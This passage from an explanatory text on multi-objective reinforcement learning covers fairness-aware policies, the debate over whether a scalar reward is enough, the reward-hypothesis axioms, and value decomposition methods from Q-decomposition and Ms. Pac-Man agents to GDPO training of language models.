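Over an episode, these changes add up to the utility of the final totals. For each recorded action, the algorithm estimates how much more or less often the best policy would take it than the recorded behaviour did, penalising policies that stray far from that behaviour. It then trains a new policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by its estimate. If the user cares about the long-run average, the algorithm also shifts weight, as it learns, to whichever objective is lagging.

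Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated taxi with two groups of passengers. The policy trained to make each episode fair served both groups in every episode, like policy C. The policy trained for a fair average served only one group in each episode and varied which one, like the coin flip. After three deliveries to the first group, the policy trained for fair episodes switched to the second group, while the policy trained for a fair average did not change its behavior.

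In another test, a simulated two-legged robot had to cover as much ground as possible for its effort. It learned a crouching walk that saved energy but made it fall in 21.3% of episodes. When the researchers added a reward component for staying upright and included it in the utility, the robot fell in only 1.7%. But the method can only learn from running totals that occur in the recordings, and recording enough combinations gets harder as the number of objectives grows.

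A multi-policy algorithm looks for a set of policies that covers the Pareto front, which is useful when nobody has settled on a trade-off yet. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) describes a method that maintains a population of policies and divides the possible trade-offs into regions. In each region it shortlists some of the better policies, picks one at random and trains it further in a direction that improves all the objectives together. It then fine-tunes the policies on either side of the largest gaps in the front.

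Researchers often judge such a set by its hypervolume, which *MOCHA* (2026) defines as the volume between the front and a chosen reference point. They also measure spacing, which is low when the policies are evenly spread along the front. With (0, 0) as the reference point, policies A, B and C have a hypervolume of 16, all of it from C, because A and B each have a component of zero. An algorithm that trains each policy on a weighted sum, as *MOCHA* does, would never find C.

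The algorithm that ranks highest on hypervolume can differ from the one that ranks best on spacing. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several algorithms on simulated robots. On a walking robot, the algorithm with the highest hypervolume, about 51,500, also had the lowest spacing. But on a swimming robot, the algorithm with the highest hypervolume, 3.2 million, had nearly nine times the spacing of the most even one, which had a hypervolume of 2.79 million.

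A set of policies that covers the Pareto front can include unfair ones. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) therefore developed multi-policy algorithms with a built-in fairness measure. They found that policies were fairer if they tracked the rewards received so far or chose some actions at random. Policy C and the coin flip show why both can help.

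### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of a single reward. For example, a squirrel that wants to minimise its hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location. They argue that in a rich enough environment, even a reward of +1 for each round pebble collected could lead an agent to understand tides, make tools and persuade people to help. Their main evidence is the Go program AlphaZero. Earlier researchers had studied openings, tactics and endgames separately, each with its own objective, while AlphaZero learned all of them from a reward for winning.

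Sutton and Barto state the reward hypothesis as the idea that a scalar reward can represent any goal. Silver and colleagues warn against confusing it with their own claim, which is about the abilities that emerge when an agent pursues one goal. Their claim could be true even if a scalar reward can't represent some other goals.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that maximising a scalar reward could produce some abilities, such as learning and imitation. Their reply starts from the premise that most intelligent agents have conflicting objectives. Animals need food, water, mates and safety, and a self-driving car must balance speed, energy use and the risk of harm. Silver and colleagues don't deny this, but hold that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk.

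Vamplew and colleagues answer that a weighted sum rules out some trade-offs, as it does with policy C. They are right, but a scalar reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. The taxi firm could pay nothing until the end of the shift, then pay an amount equal to the smaller of the two passenger counts. The reward would be a single number, and C would earn the most.

The next premise concerns lexicographic goals, in which the second objective matters only when two options are exactly equal on the first, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only if they share the first. When the objectives vary continuously, no single number can reproduce this order. Adding the objectives together with a very large weight on the first is often good enough in practice. If there are finitely many states and actions, some weight is large enough to make the right policy score highest, although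 it may still rank other policies wrongly.

The two groups also disagree about which approach is more general. Silver and colleagues regard multi-objective learning as a special case, and argue that a solution to the general problem would cover it. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a scalar is a vector with one component, so the vector is the general case. This is mathematically true, but an agent with a vector-valued reward still needs a rule that ranks A, B and C in order to choose between them, and keeping the components separate postpones that decision.

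Another of their premises is that postponing it lets an agent adapt faster when priorities change. If the taxi firm decides next month that southern passengers matter twice as much, an agent that has learned about both components can switch policies almost immediately, while one that has only seen a combined score has to learn again. This is a good argument for vectors when goals change, but Silver and colleagues were asking what can emerge from pursuing one goal.

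Vamplew and colleagues also cite biology as evidence against a single objective. Evolution selects for reproduction, but the animals it produces have many separate drives, and they value food more when they are hungry. However, a scalar reward can also depend on the animal's state. An animal could receive a reward of 5 for eating when hungry and 1 for eating when full, so a change in how much it values food relative to water does not by itself show that the brain keeps separate rewards.

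The two positions are closest on signals the agent generates itself. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with one external reward might develop its own internal rewards, though they consider it more practical to design several from the start. Silver and colleagues accept that an agent can use other signals, such as predictions of what it will observe, to help it maximise the reward. They still disagree mainly about what the designer should provide, which Vamplew's group also sees as a safety issue.

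### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which goals a scalar reward can represent. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over histories, and a history is a sequence of observations and actions. X ≿ Y means X is at least as good as Y, and X ~ Y means they are equally good. The mixture pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise, and t·X means event t happens, then X follows.

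| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other | X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X |
| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle | If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one doesn't change their order | X ≿ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z ≿ pY + (1 − p)Z, for 0 < p < 1 |
| Continuity | If Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble on X and Z is exactly as good as Y | If X ≿ Y ≿ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ~ Y for some p from 0 to 1 |
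| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two prospects multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor | (1/(1 + γ))(t·X) + (γ/(1 + γ))Y ~ (1/(1 + γ))(t·Y) + (γ/(1 + γ))X |

In the last axiom, γ is the discount rate for event t. It lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from one event to another. The axiom is easier to read in terms of utility, where it becomes

u(t·X) − u(t·Y) = γ(t)[u(X) − u(Y)]

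The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used them to show when a person's choices amount to maximising an average utility. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth and proved that preferences satisfy all five exactly when a Markov reward can represent them. Under such a reward, the utility of an event t followed by a history h is

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This has the same form as the step-by-step equation for the return. The proof has also been formalised in the proof checker Lean.

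The taxi firm's goals violate different axioms depending on when it applies the utility. If it cares about the smaller component of the average, its goals violate independence. Policies A and B are then equally good, each with a utility of 0. By independence, they should remain equally good when each is mixed half and half with B. But mixing A with B gives a utility of 5, while mixing B with itself just gives B, which has a utility of 0.

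If every shift matters, the firm's preferences satisfy the first four axioms, because it maximises an average utility, but they break the fifth. Taken alone, carrying four passengers in the south is as good as carrying four in the north, since the smaller component is 0 either way. But if the taxi has already carried four passengers in the north, going south brings the totals to (4, 4), with a utility of 4, while staying in the north gives (8, 0), with a utility of 0. The earlier trips have turned a difference of 0 into a difference of 4, which no discount rate can do.

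Lexicographic goals violate continuity. Let X be a safe shift with ten passengers, Y a safe shift with five, and Z a fatal crash. If safety takes absolute priority, X is better than Y, but any gamble between X and Z is worse than Y, however small the chance of Z. So no probability of Z makes the gamble exactly as good as Y.

In the 1950s, Melvin Hausner proved that preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity can still be represented by a vector of utilities compared lexicographically. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extended this to sequences of events and showed that two numbers are enough if there is a single infinitely bad outcome and the other outcomes obey continuity among themselves. In the paper's example, the agent turns down a large reward when the route to it is more dangerous, but takes the reward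 when both routes are equally dangerous. To do this, it has to track both the probability of staying safe and the expected reward.

This is the clearest case in which a vector is necessary, but few real goals are strictly lexicographic. A taxi that put safety strictly first would never make a trip, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal crash. Most people who say that safety comes first would accept a small enough risk for a large enough benefit, and such preferences can satisfy continuity.

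Bowling and colleagues also show that a goal with a constraint, such as carrying as many passengers as possible while keeping average fuel use below a limit, can violate both independence and continuity. Completeness is also questionable, because someone may be unable to rank justice against mercy, which is different from finding them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals with incomparable values. A vector-valued reward can leave such values unranked, but the agent must still choose an action.

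### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

The axioms are about preferences between prospects, whereas *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) starts from the behaviour a designer wants. In one of its examples, an agent moves between two states and has the same two actions available in each. The designer will accept any policy that takes different actions in the two states, but not one that takes the same action in both.

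No Markov reward can make exactly those two policies optimal. If both are optimal, each action must be optimal in each state, because one of the two policies uses it there. Any combination of optimal actions is also optimal, including the two combinations the designer wanted to rule out. For the same reason, no Markov reward can express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position. Moving north is right if the agent has been moving north and wrong if it has been moving east, but the reward can't depend on the agent's earlier moves.

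Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested in small environments, and nearly every setting had some sets that no reward could express. The proportion that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers also developed an efficient method that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it needs a complete description of the environment, which a designer rarely has.

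Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a more general result about goals that rank policies by their average returns on several objectives. If any scalar Markov reward produces the same ranking as such a goal, then some weighted sum of the objectives' rewards does too. A goal based on the smallest return therefore has no equivalent scalar reward, unless the same objective always has the smallest return. Lexicographic goals, apart from trivial cases, and goals that count how many objectives reach a target also have no equivalent scalar reward.

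The theorem assumes that the reward must rank all policies correctly. If the designer only wants a particular policy to be optimal, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, the reward can simply give the agent +1 whenever it takes that action. But to write that reward, the designer must already know what the policy does in every state. Skalse and Abate require the complete ranking because agents in complex environments seldom find the best policy, so the reward must also rank the mediocre ones correctly.

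They also show that a Markov reward generally can't express aversion to risk. For example, someone may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. This need not contradict the claim in *Reward is enough* that a scalar reward can represent attitudes to risk, because Silver's group let the environment's signals depend on the whole history, while the theorem covers only rewards that depend on the current state and action.

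### What it costs to remember the totals

A policy that depends on the past can become Markov if the state includes the relevant part of the past. For the taxi, that means the running totals. Suppose that policy C carries four passengers in the north during the first half of the shift and four in the south during the second half. If the reward is the change in utility, as in Kim's algorithm, C receives

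first half: min(4, 0) − min(0, 0) = 0

second half: min(4, 4) − min(4, 0) = 4

Its return is 4. Policies A and B and the coin flip receive nothing in either half. An ordinary algorithm that maximises this scalar reward will therefore prefer C, which it would not do under any weighted sum. The state has to include the totals because carrying four southern passengers in the second half is worth 4 after a northern first half and 0 after a southern one.

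The same method works for any goal that assigns a utility to each whole episode. More generally, Bowling and colleagues point out that a scalar reward can express any preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, as long as the reward may depend on the complete history. The method doesn't help if the firm cares only about the average over many shifts, because under any scalar reward the coin flip's expected return is halfway between those of A and B, so it can't beat both. The firm could treat a hundred shifts as one long episode, which would let the taxi alternate between north and south, but the taxi would have to keep its totals from one shift to the next.

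One drawback is that including the totals in the state multiplies the number of states. If each total can be any whole number from 0 to 10, each original state becomes 121 states with two objectives and 1,331 with three. The agent then needs experience of many more states, or a way to generalise between them.

Another drawback appears after training. An ordinary agent with a fixed policy no longer needs its reward, but Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that an agent whose policy depends on its reward totals must keep receiving rewards to update them. This isn't a problem in a video game, but researchers who train robots to fold clothes or handle liquids may measure success with thermal cameras and motion sensors that they don't intend to install in every home.

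Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to estimate the rewards after deployment, but show how this can fail. In their example, the first step gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the agent then chooses which component gets another 4. An agent that observes the first reward can always finish with (4, 4). A model that predicts the average reward would always output (2, 2), so the agent would choose wrongly half the time, for an average utility of 2. If a safer route guaranteed (3, 3), an agent without access to the true rewards should take it. The designer therefore needs to know before training whether the rewards will be available after deployment.

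### Expressing a goal and teaching it

The proofs about which goals a scalar reward can express concern what an agent would do once it had found the best policy, and don't address how long finding it would take. Abel and colleagues distinguish between using reward to define a task and using it as "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn the task. Their theorems cover only the first use.

With the totals in the state, the scalar reward expresses the firm's goal perfectly, but a taxi following policy C gets no reward for its four northern passengers until it also goes south. It will probably do that by chance at first, and then it has to work out that the first half of the shift mattered. A vector-valued reward would total (4, 0) by the end of the first half. The taxi would still need the utility function to decide what to do next, but it could already learn how to find passengers in the north.

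Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and note that learning would fail in some environments. A scalar penalty can express a rat's goal of avoiding illness, but the rat usually has only one illness to learn from.

Some evidence suggests that extra components help even when the goal is a single number. Vamplew and colleagues cite experiments in which splitting one reward into several related ones helped agents learn. Abel and colleagues compared two scalar rewards in a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent sometimes slipped sideways. One reward was the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, and the other came from their method for turning acceptable policies into a reward. Over 50 runs, the agent learned an acceptable policy faster with the second. But the usual reward also favoured slightly different policies, so the comparison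 doesn't isolate the effect on learning.

A recent case involves language-model agents that search for information to answer questions. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that combines a score for the answer with a score for progress in finding the right documents:

reward = answer score + 0.25 × retrieval progress

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Training compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that did better than the others. If five attempts all give equally bad answers, the answer score provides nothing to learn from. But if one of them has a progress score of 0.8 and the average is 0.4, that attempt is now 0.1 above average overall, so training reinforces that way of searching.

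The reward is still a scalar, and the progress bonus helps by giving the agent more information to learn from. The bonus has a weight of 0.25, so a perfect answer always earns more than a completely wrong one. But the bonus also slightly changes what the agent is trying to achieve, because a worse answer can earn more than a better one. An answer score of 0.5 with progress of 0.9 earns 0.725, while an answer score of 0.6 with progress of 0.2 earns 0.65.

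## Splitting value by the source of the reward

If an agent adds up its reward components, such as food and water, before it learns, it has one value for each situation and can't separate how much each component contributes. It can instead learn a separate value for each component and add the values only when it chooses an action. This suits goals that are a weighted sum of the components, but other goals need extra work. For example, *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) transforms the rewards first, because adding the original values would not respect strict priorities.

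To choose between actions, the agent needs action values. Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. With n sources of reward, the total is

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars introduced this design in 2003 under the name Q-decomposition. Each source of reward has its own subagent, which learns its own action values. A central arbitrator adds them up and picks the action.

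Splitting the values does not automatically make learning faster. Suppose the agent stores values in a table and uses the same step size for every component. With two components, the prediction errors add up to

δ₁ + δ₂ = (r₁ + r₂) + γ(V₁(s′) + V₂(s′)) − (V₁(s) + V₂(s)) = δ

where s′ is the next state. This is the error that a single learner would have calculated from the summed reward, so the separate values always add up to what the single learner would have stored. Any gain has to come from treating the components differently. One component might depend on only a small part of the situation, for example, or the agent might want to change the weights later. Components can also have their own eligibility traces. In *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the trace for each component fades according to how unpredictable its own part of the state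 is, so a surprising noise need not weaken a trace that connects food with illness.

### How much noise a shared score adds

The gain is easier to see when different parts of a learner control different things, like Han Solo and Chewbacca in *Big picture of phasic dopamine*. Suppose Han wants to know whether a new way of aiming is better than the old one. The new way is worth 1 extra point per battle, but luck makes his score vary with a standard deviation σ of 2 points. If he tries each way in n battles, the standard error of the difference he measures is

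√(2σ²/n)

With 32 battles for each way of aiming, this comes to 0.5, or half the size of the effect.

If Han sees only the sum of his own score and Chewbacca's, Chewbacca's luck and experiments with flying add more noise. If that noise is independent of Han's and equally large, the variance doubles, and Han needs 64 battles for each way of aiming to get the same precision. When N crew members share a score, the standard error is

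√(2Nσ²/n)

so each of them needs N times as many battles. In a crew of 100, Han would need 3,200 battles for each way of aiming.

This calculation assumes that Han's aim affects only Han's score. If steady flying makes shooting easier, a score for flying alone gives Chewbacca no reason to fly steadily, and the crew may do worse than one with a shared score. The calculation also assumes that Han can't tell which part of the shared score came from Chewbacca. If he can see how well the ship is flying, he can predict Chewbacca's part and subtract it, which leaves only the noise he can't predict.

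### When each learner expects to be in charge

An animal has only one body, so its food learner and water learner have to share every action. Suppose the animal comes to a fork. Going left leads to a second choice, between 10 units of food and 10 units of water. Going right leads to 6 units of each. If food and water are equally valuable and there is no discounting, the animal should go right, because it will collect 12 units in total rather than 10.

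Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values, would update each component like this:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α[rᵢ + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

The max term is the value of the best next action for component i alone. For food, the best action after going left is to take the food, so the food learner's value for going left is 10. The water learner's value for going left is also 10.

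| | Food value | Water value | Sum | What the animal actually gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Right | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

The animal goes left and loses 2 units every time. More experience doesn't help, because the food learner really would get 10 units if it made the second choice, and so would the water learner. The mistake is in adding the two values, since the animal can't make both choices. In general,

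maxₐ [Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a)] ≤ maxₐ Q₁(s, a) + maxₐ Q₂(s, a)

and the two sides are equal only if some action is best for both components.

Russell and Zimdars called this mistake the "illusion of control". *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that it can even stop an agent from doing anything, using an agent that can go for either of two goals or stay put. Suppose an animal stands between 10 units of food and 10 units of water and can have only one of them. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, eating now is worth 10. Waiting one step is worth 9 to the food learner and 9 to the water learner, for a total of 18, so the animal waits. The same calculation applies at every step, so the animal waits forever. With rewards r₁ and r₂, this happens whenever γ is greater than both r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and r₂/(r₁ + r₂).

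Russell and Zimdars's repair is to evaluate every component under the policy that the agent actually follows. Each learner uses an update called Sarsa:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α[rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

Here a′ is the arbitrator's next action, which all the learners share. If the arbitrator takes the food after going left, the food learner values left at 10 and the water learner values it at 0. If it takes food half the time and water the other half, each learner values left at 5. Either way the total is 10, and the animal goes right. Since all the values now describe one policy, they again add up to what a single learner would have stored. Russell and Zimdars showed that the agent can reach the best overall policy.

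Evaluating the real policy makes the food learner's values depend on everything that affects the arbitrator. If the arbitrator switches from food to water at the second choice, the food value of going left falls from 10 to 0, even though the food is still there. A food learner without information about water can't predict this. Splitting the reward is attractive partly because each learner can ignore most of the situation, and this dependence can take that advantage away.

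### Reusing stored values when needs change

Successor features are a general way to store separate predictions that an agent can reuse when its priorities change. The designer first writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, which might be the units of food and water that the agent receives at each step:

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The agent then learns to predict the discounted total of each feature φᵢ under its current policy, and multiplies the predictions by the weights:

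ψᵢ(s, a) = E(φᵢ,ₜ₊₁ + γφᵢ,ₜ₊₂ + γ²φᵢ,ₜ₊₃ + …)

Q(s, a) = w₁ψ₁(s, a) + w₂ψ₂(s, a) + …

Successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, generalise Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, in which each feature records a visit to one state. When the reward weights on the features change, the agent can immediately calculate new action values from its stored predictions.

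But those predictions still describe the old policy. Suppose the animal at the fork has always been hungry, so its stored policy takes the food after going left. Its predictions are 10 food and no water for left, and 6 of each for right. If it now needs only water, it values left at 0 and right at 6, so it goes right, although it could get 10 units of water by going left. To fix this, Barreto and colleagues store predictions for several policies and use whichever gives the highest value for each action. If the animal had also stored predictions for a policy that takes the water after going left, it would value left at 10 and choose it. They proved that, with accurate predictions, an agent that does this performs at least as well as it would with any single stored policy.

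Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose a simpler version as a model of how animals adapt to hunger and thirst. Each type of reward has its own value function and prediction error, and the animal's needs determine the weights:

r(x) = Σᵢ mᵢrᵢ(x)

δᵢ = rᵢ(x) + γVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x)

V(x) = Σᵢ mᵢVᵢ(x)

Here x is the animal's present state in the environment, x′ is its next state and mᵢ is how much it currently needs reward i. The prediction error doesn't include mᵢ, so an animal can learn where to find water even when it isn't thirsty.

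Suppose an animal has learned that a valley is worth 8 in food and 1 in water, while a riverbank is worth 2 in food and 6 in water. When the animal is hungry, it gives food a weight of 1 and water a weight of 0.2. When it is thirsty, it swaps the weights.

| | Stored values (food, water) | Total when hungry | Total when thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | (8, 1) | 8.2 | 2.6 |
| Riverbank | (2, 6) | 3.2 | 6.4 |

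As soon as the animal is thirsty instead of hungry, it prefers the riverbank. A learner that had stored only the totals 8.2 and 3.2 would keep going to the valley. With a step size of 0.5, it would take four visits for its estimate of the valley to fall below 3.2. A scalar learner whose state included hunger and thirst would need experience with different levels of each, or a good way to generalise between them. Millidge and colleagues wanted to explain cases without that experience, such as rats that, the first time they lack salt, seek out a salty drink that used to disgust them.

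The needs have to act on the stored values. Millidge and colleagues discuss a similar earlier model in which the need multiplies the reward during learning, and the animal adds the resulting values. The two models behave the same while needs stay constant, but when needs change, the earlier one has to relearn its values. Real animals may do some of both. Fish that first encountered a stimulus when hungry later chose it more often than an equally palatable one they first encountered when full. To account for such results, Millidge and colleagues also describe a version in which the need multiplies the prediction error, so a full animal learns little about food.

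Millidge and colleagues tested their model on a simulated 6 × 6 room with three objects, only one of which was valuable at a time. When the valuable object changed, their agent adapted about as well as one with a successor representation, and better than an ordinary temporal-difference learner. Their agent and the successor-representation agent both still needed some retraining after each change. Millidge and colleagues suggest this was because the stored predictions were imprecise, but an outdated policy, as at the fork, could have the same effect.

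The reward bases used much less memory. The agent stored three values for each of the 36 squares, or 108 numbers, while the successor representation stored 36 × 36 = 1,296. But the larger table works for a reward on any square, whereas the agent with reward bases can change only the weights of the three rewards it already has. If it had never kept a separate value for salt, for example, it couldn't suddenly start looking for salt.

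### A learner for every object in Ms. Pac-Man

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known demonstration of split values. Its first experiment used a 10 × 10 grid with fruits worth +1 each at 5 of 10 possible locations. The value of the whole situation depends on the agent's position and on which fruits are left, which gives roughly 60,000 combinations. But the value of heading for one fruit depends only on the agent's position, so ten separate learners need to consider only about 100 situations each.

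The researchers compared their architecture, HRA, with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained by Q-learning. The two networks were the same except that HRA had a separate set of outputs for each fruit location. HRA learned to collect the fruit much faster. Limiting each set of outputs to input about the relevant fruit improved HRA further, but the same change to the network made the DQN worse.

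HRA did best when each learner estimated what would happen if the agent moved at random. These values avoid the illusion of control because all the learners evaluate the same policy. At the fork, a random second choice gives an average of 5 food and 5 water, so left totals 10 and the agent correctly goes right for 12. Random values can also be wrong. If left instead led to a choice between 20 units of food and nothing, its value would still be 10, and the agent would go right and miss the 20. Van Seijen and colleagues accept this risk because random values are easier to learn.

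In Ms. Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eats pellets and avoids ghosts. HRA learned how easily random movement would lead from each position to every other position, and multiplied the result by the value of whatever was there. A pellet was worth 10, and contact with a dangerous ghost was initially worth -1,000. HRA learned nearly 1,800 of these predictions and chose each move by adding up the weighted predictions for the objects on the screen. Van Seijen and colleagues compared its scores with those of A3C, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, from the game's usual start and from random points in games people had played.

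| | Usual start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human player | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C, given object positions | 2,423 | 589 |

HRA needed about 150 million frames of play, compared with 800 million for A3C. A3C did about as well with object positions as with the raw image, so object positions alone don't explain HRA's advantage. But HRA's designers also specified how much each object was worth, gave it separate predictions for each of the game's four maps and added bonuses for exploration. The fruit experiment is better evidence for splitting the reward, because the split was the only help the basic version of HRA received there.

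The weights also needed adjusting. HRA's score at first rose to about 10,000 points, then fell. When only a few pellets were left, the large negative values for the ghosts outweighed the pellets' values, and the program stopped finishing levels. The random policy may have contributed, since a player who moves at random runs into ghosts far more often than a skilled one. The researchers solved the problem by rescaling the total for the edible objects to between 0 and 1 and reducing the ghost penalty to 10. A later version also memorised successful sequences of moves and reached the maximum score of 999,990, but this worked only because the game always starts the same way.

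### Four needs in one agent

Ms. Pac-Man has a single score, but an animal has to keep several bodily conditions within limits. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) simulated an agent with four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or hydration. Each level started at 0.5, had a target of 5 and fell by 0.004 at every step. The agent could raise each one by visiting a different part of a grid, and had one lifetime of 30,000 steps to learn how.

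One version of the agent had a single DQN, which received a reward for reducing the combined distance from all four targets. The modular version had four smaller DQNs, each with a reward for one level, and chose the action with the highest sum of their values. Both versions had the same total number of parameters. The single network needed a long period of random exploration to do well, while the modular agent did as well or better with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that actions favored by one module provide exploration for the others. For example, when the agent goes to get food, its water module also receives data from a new part of the grid.

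Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered. The modular agent kept the other three levels close to their targets, but the single network got worse at controlling them and did not clearly recover.

The comparison also changed the reward, though. If dᵢ is the distance of level i from its target, the single network's reward was the reduction in

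√(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

while each module's reward was the reduction in its own dᵢ². Suppose that water is 4 below its target, food is 1 below and the other levels are on target. Correcting the food level earns the food module 1 point, but it earns the single network only √257 − √256, or about 0.03. With the fourth level stuck at 20, its distance from the target is 15, and the same correction earns the single network about 0.002 if the fourth level stays in the formula. The single network may therefore have struggled partly because its reward almost disappeared. A fairer test would give it the sum of the four modules' rewards.

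The group then ran a larger set of simulations, reported in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (PNAS, 2023). Modular agents again explored without being told to. They also coped better with changing environments and kept their needs balanced as the number of needs grew, which the study attributes to this exploration and to more efficient internal representations. These results come from simulated agents and don't show that animals' brains are divided in the same way.

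### Several rewards for one language model

Developers of language models also have to combine rewards, such as those for accuracy, length and format. In 2023, Zeqiu Wu and colleagues asked people to mark the faults in a model's answers to questions and trained three reward models on the results. One scored short stretches of text for relevance, another scored sentences for factual accuracy, and a third scored whole answers for completeness. The researchers trained the language model on a weighted sum of these scores and could change its behaviour by changing the weights. Giving relevance more weight, for example, produced shorter answers.

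Many developers now use a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the method calculates an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The group average acts as a value function because it estimates the model's expected reward on that question. With several rewards, developers usually add them up and calculate the advantage from the sum.

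*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make quite different results look the same. In the table, the model writes two answers to each question, and each answer earns one point for being correct and one for having the right format.

| | First answer (correct, format) | Second answer (correct, format) | Advantages from the summed reward | Advantages from separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
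| Question A | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Question B | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |

On question A, the totals are 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. On question B, they are 0 and 2, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages for both questions, although the second answer to B is right in both respects and the second answer to A only has the right format. Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, instead calculates an advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages, so the better answer gets a stronger signal. It then rescales the results across the whole batch of questions so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

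The difference comes entirely from dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting averages alone would give the same result before or after adding the rewards, just as separate prediction errors add up to the ordinary one. Division also determines how much each reward counts. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that if developers add the rewards first, the one that varies most can dominate the result, whatever its intended weight.

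*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that adding rewards before normalising them discards information about the trade-off between them, while normalising each reward separately generally preserves it. Separate normalisation can still lose this information, though. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but the advantages for the two rewards are exact opposites, so they cancel out when weighted equally.

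The discarded information isn't useful if a developer only wants the highest total, because two answers with the same total are then equally good. In that case, separate normalisation can favour the wrong answer. Suppose four answers score 2, 0, 2 and 0 for content, and only the second gets a point for format. The first answer's total is 2 and the second's is 1. But the format point is rarer, so it counts for more after normalisation, and the second answer gets an advantage of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for the first.

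In practice, GDPO often did better than GRPO. Liu and colleagues trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters to use software tools, rewarding it for correct requests and for the right format. Over five runs, its average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the right format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When the researchers left out the division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format. Others have since used GDPO to train models that design molecules (*C-MORAL*, 2026) and models that search for information (*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, 2026), and to improve prompts for image generators (*APE*, 2026).

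The results in mathematics were more mixed. Liu and colleagues gave three models one point for a correct answer and another for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). GRPO was slightly more accurate on a few tests. On problems from the AIME, a difficult American competition, GDPO was more accurate with all three models, but both methods left the models less accurate than before training. The accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 55.4% to 53.1% with GDPO and to 50.2% with GRPO. Learning to give short answers was easier than learning to give correct ones, and in the training runs the researchers plotted, the models learned to be brief first, which made them less accurate.

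A smaller weight on length did not reliably fix this. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. The researchers had more success when they gave the point for length only if the answer was also correct. With that rule, GDPO training raised the model's accuracy on AIME to 57.7% and cut the share of its answers that were too long from 85.6% to 12.3%.

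## General value functions and the Horde architecture

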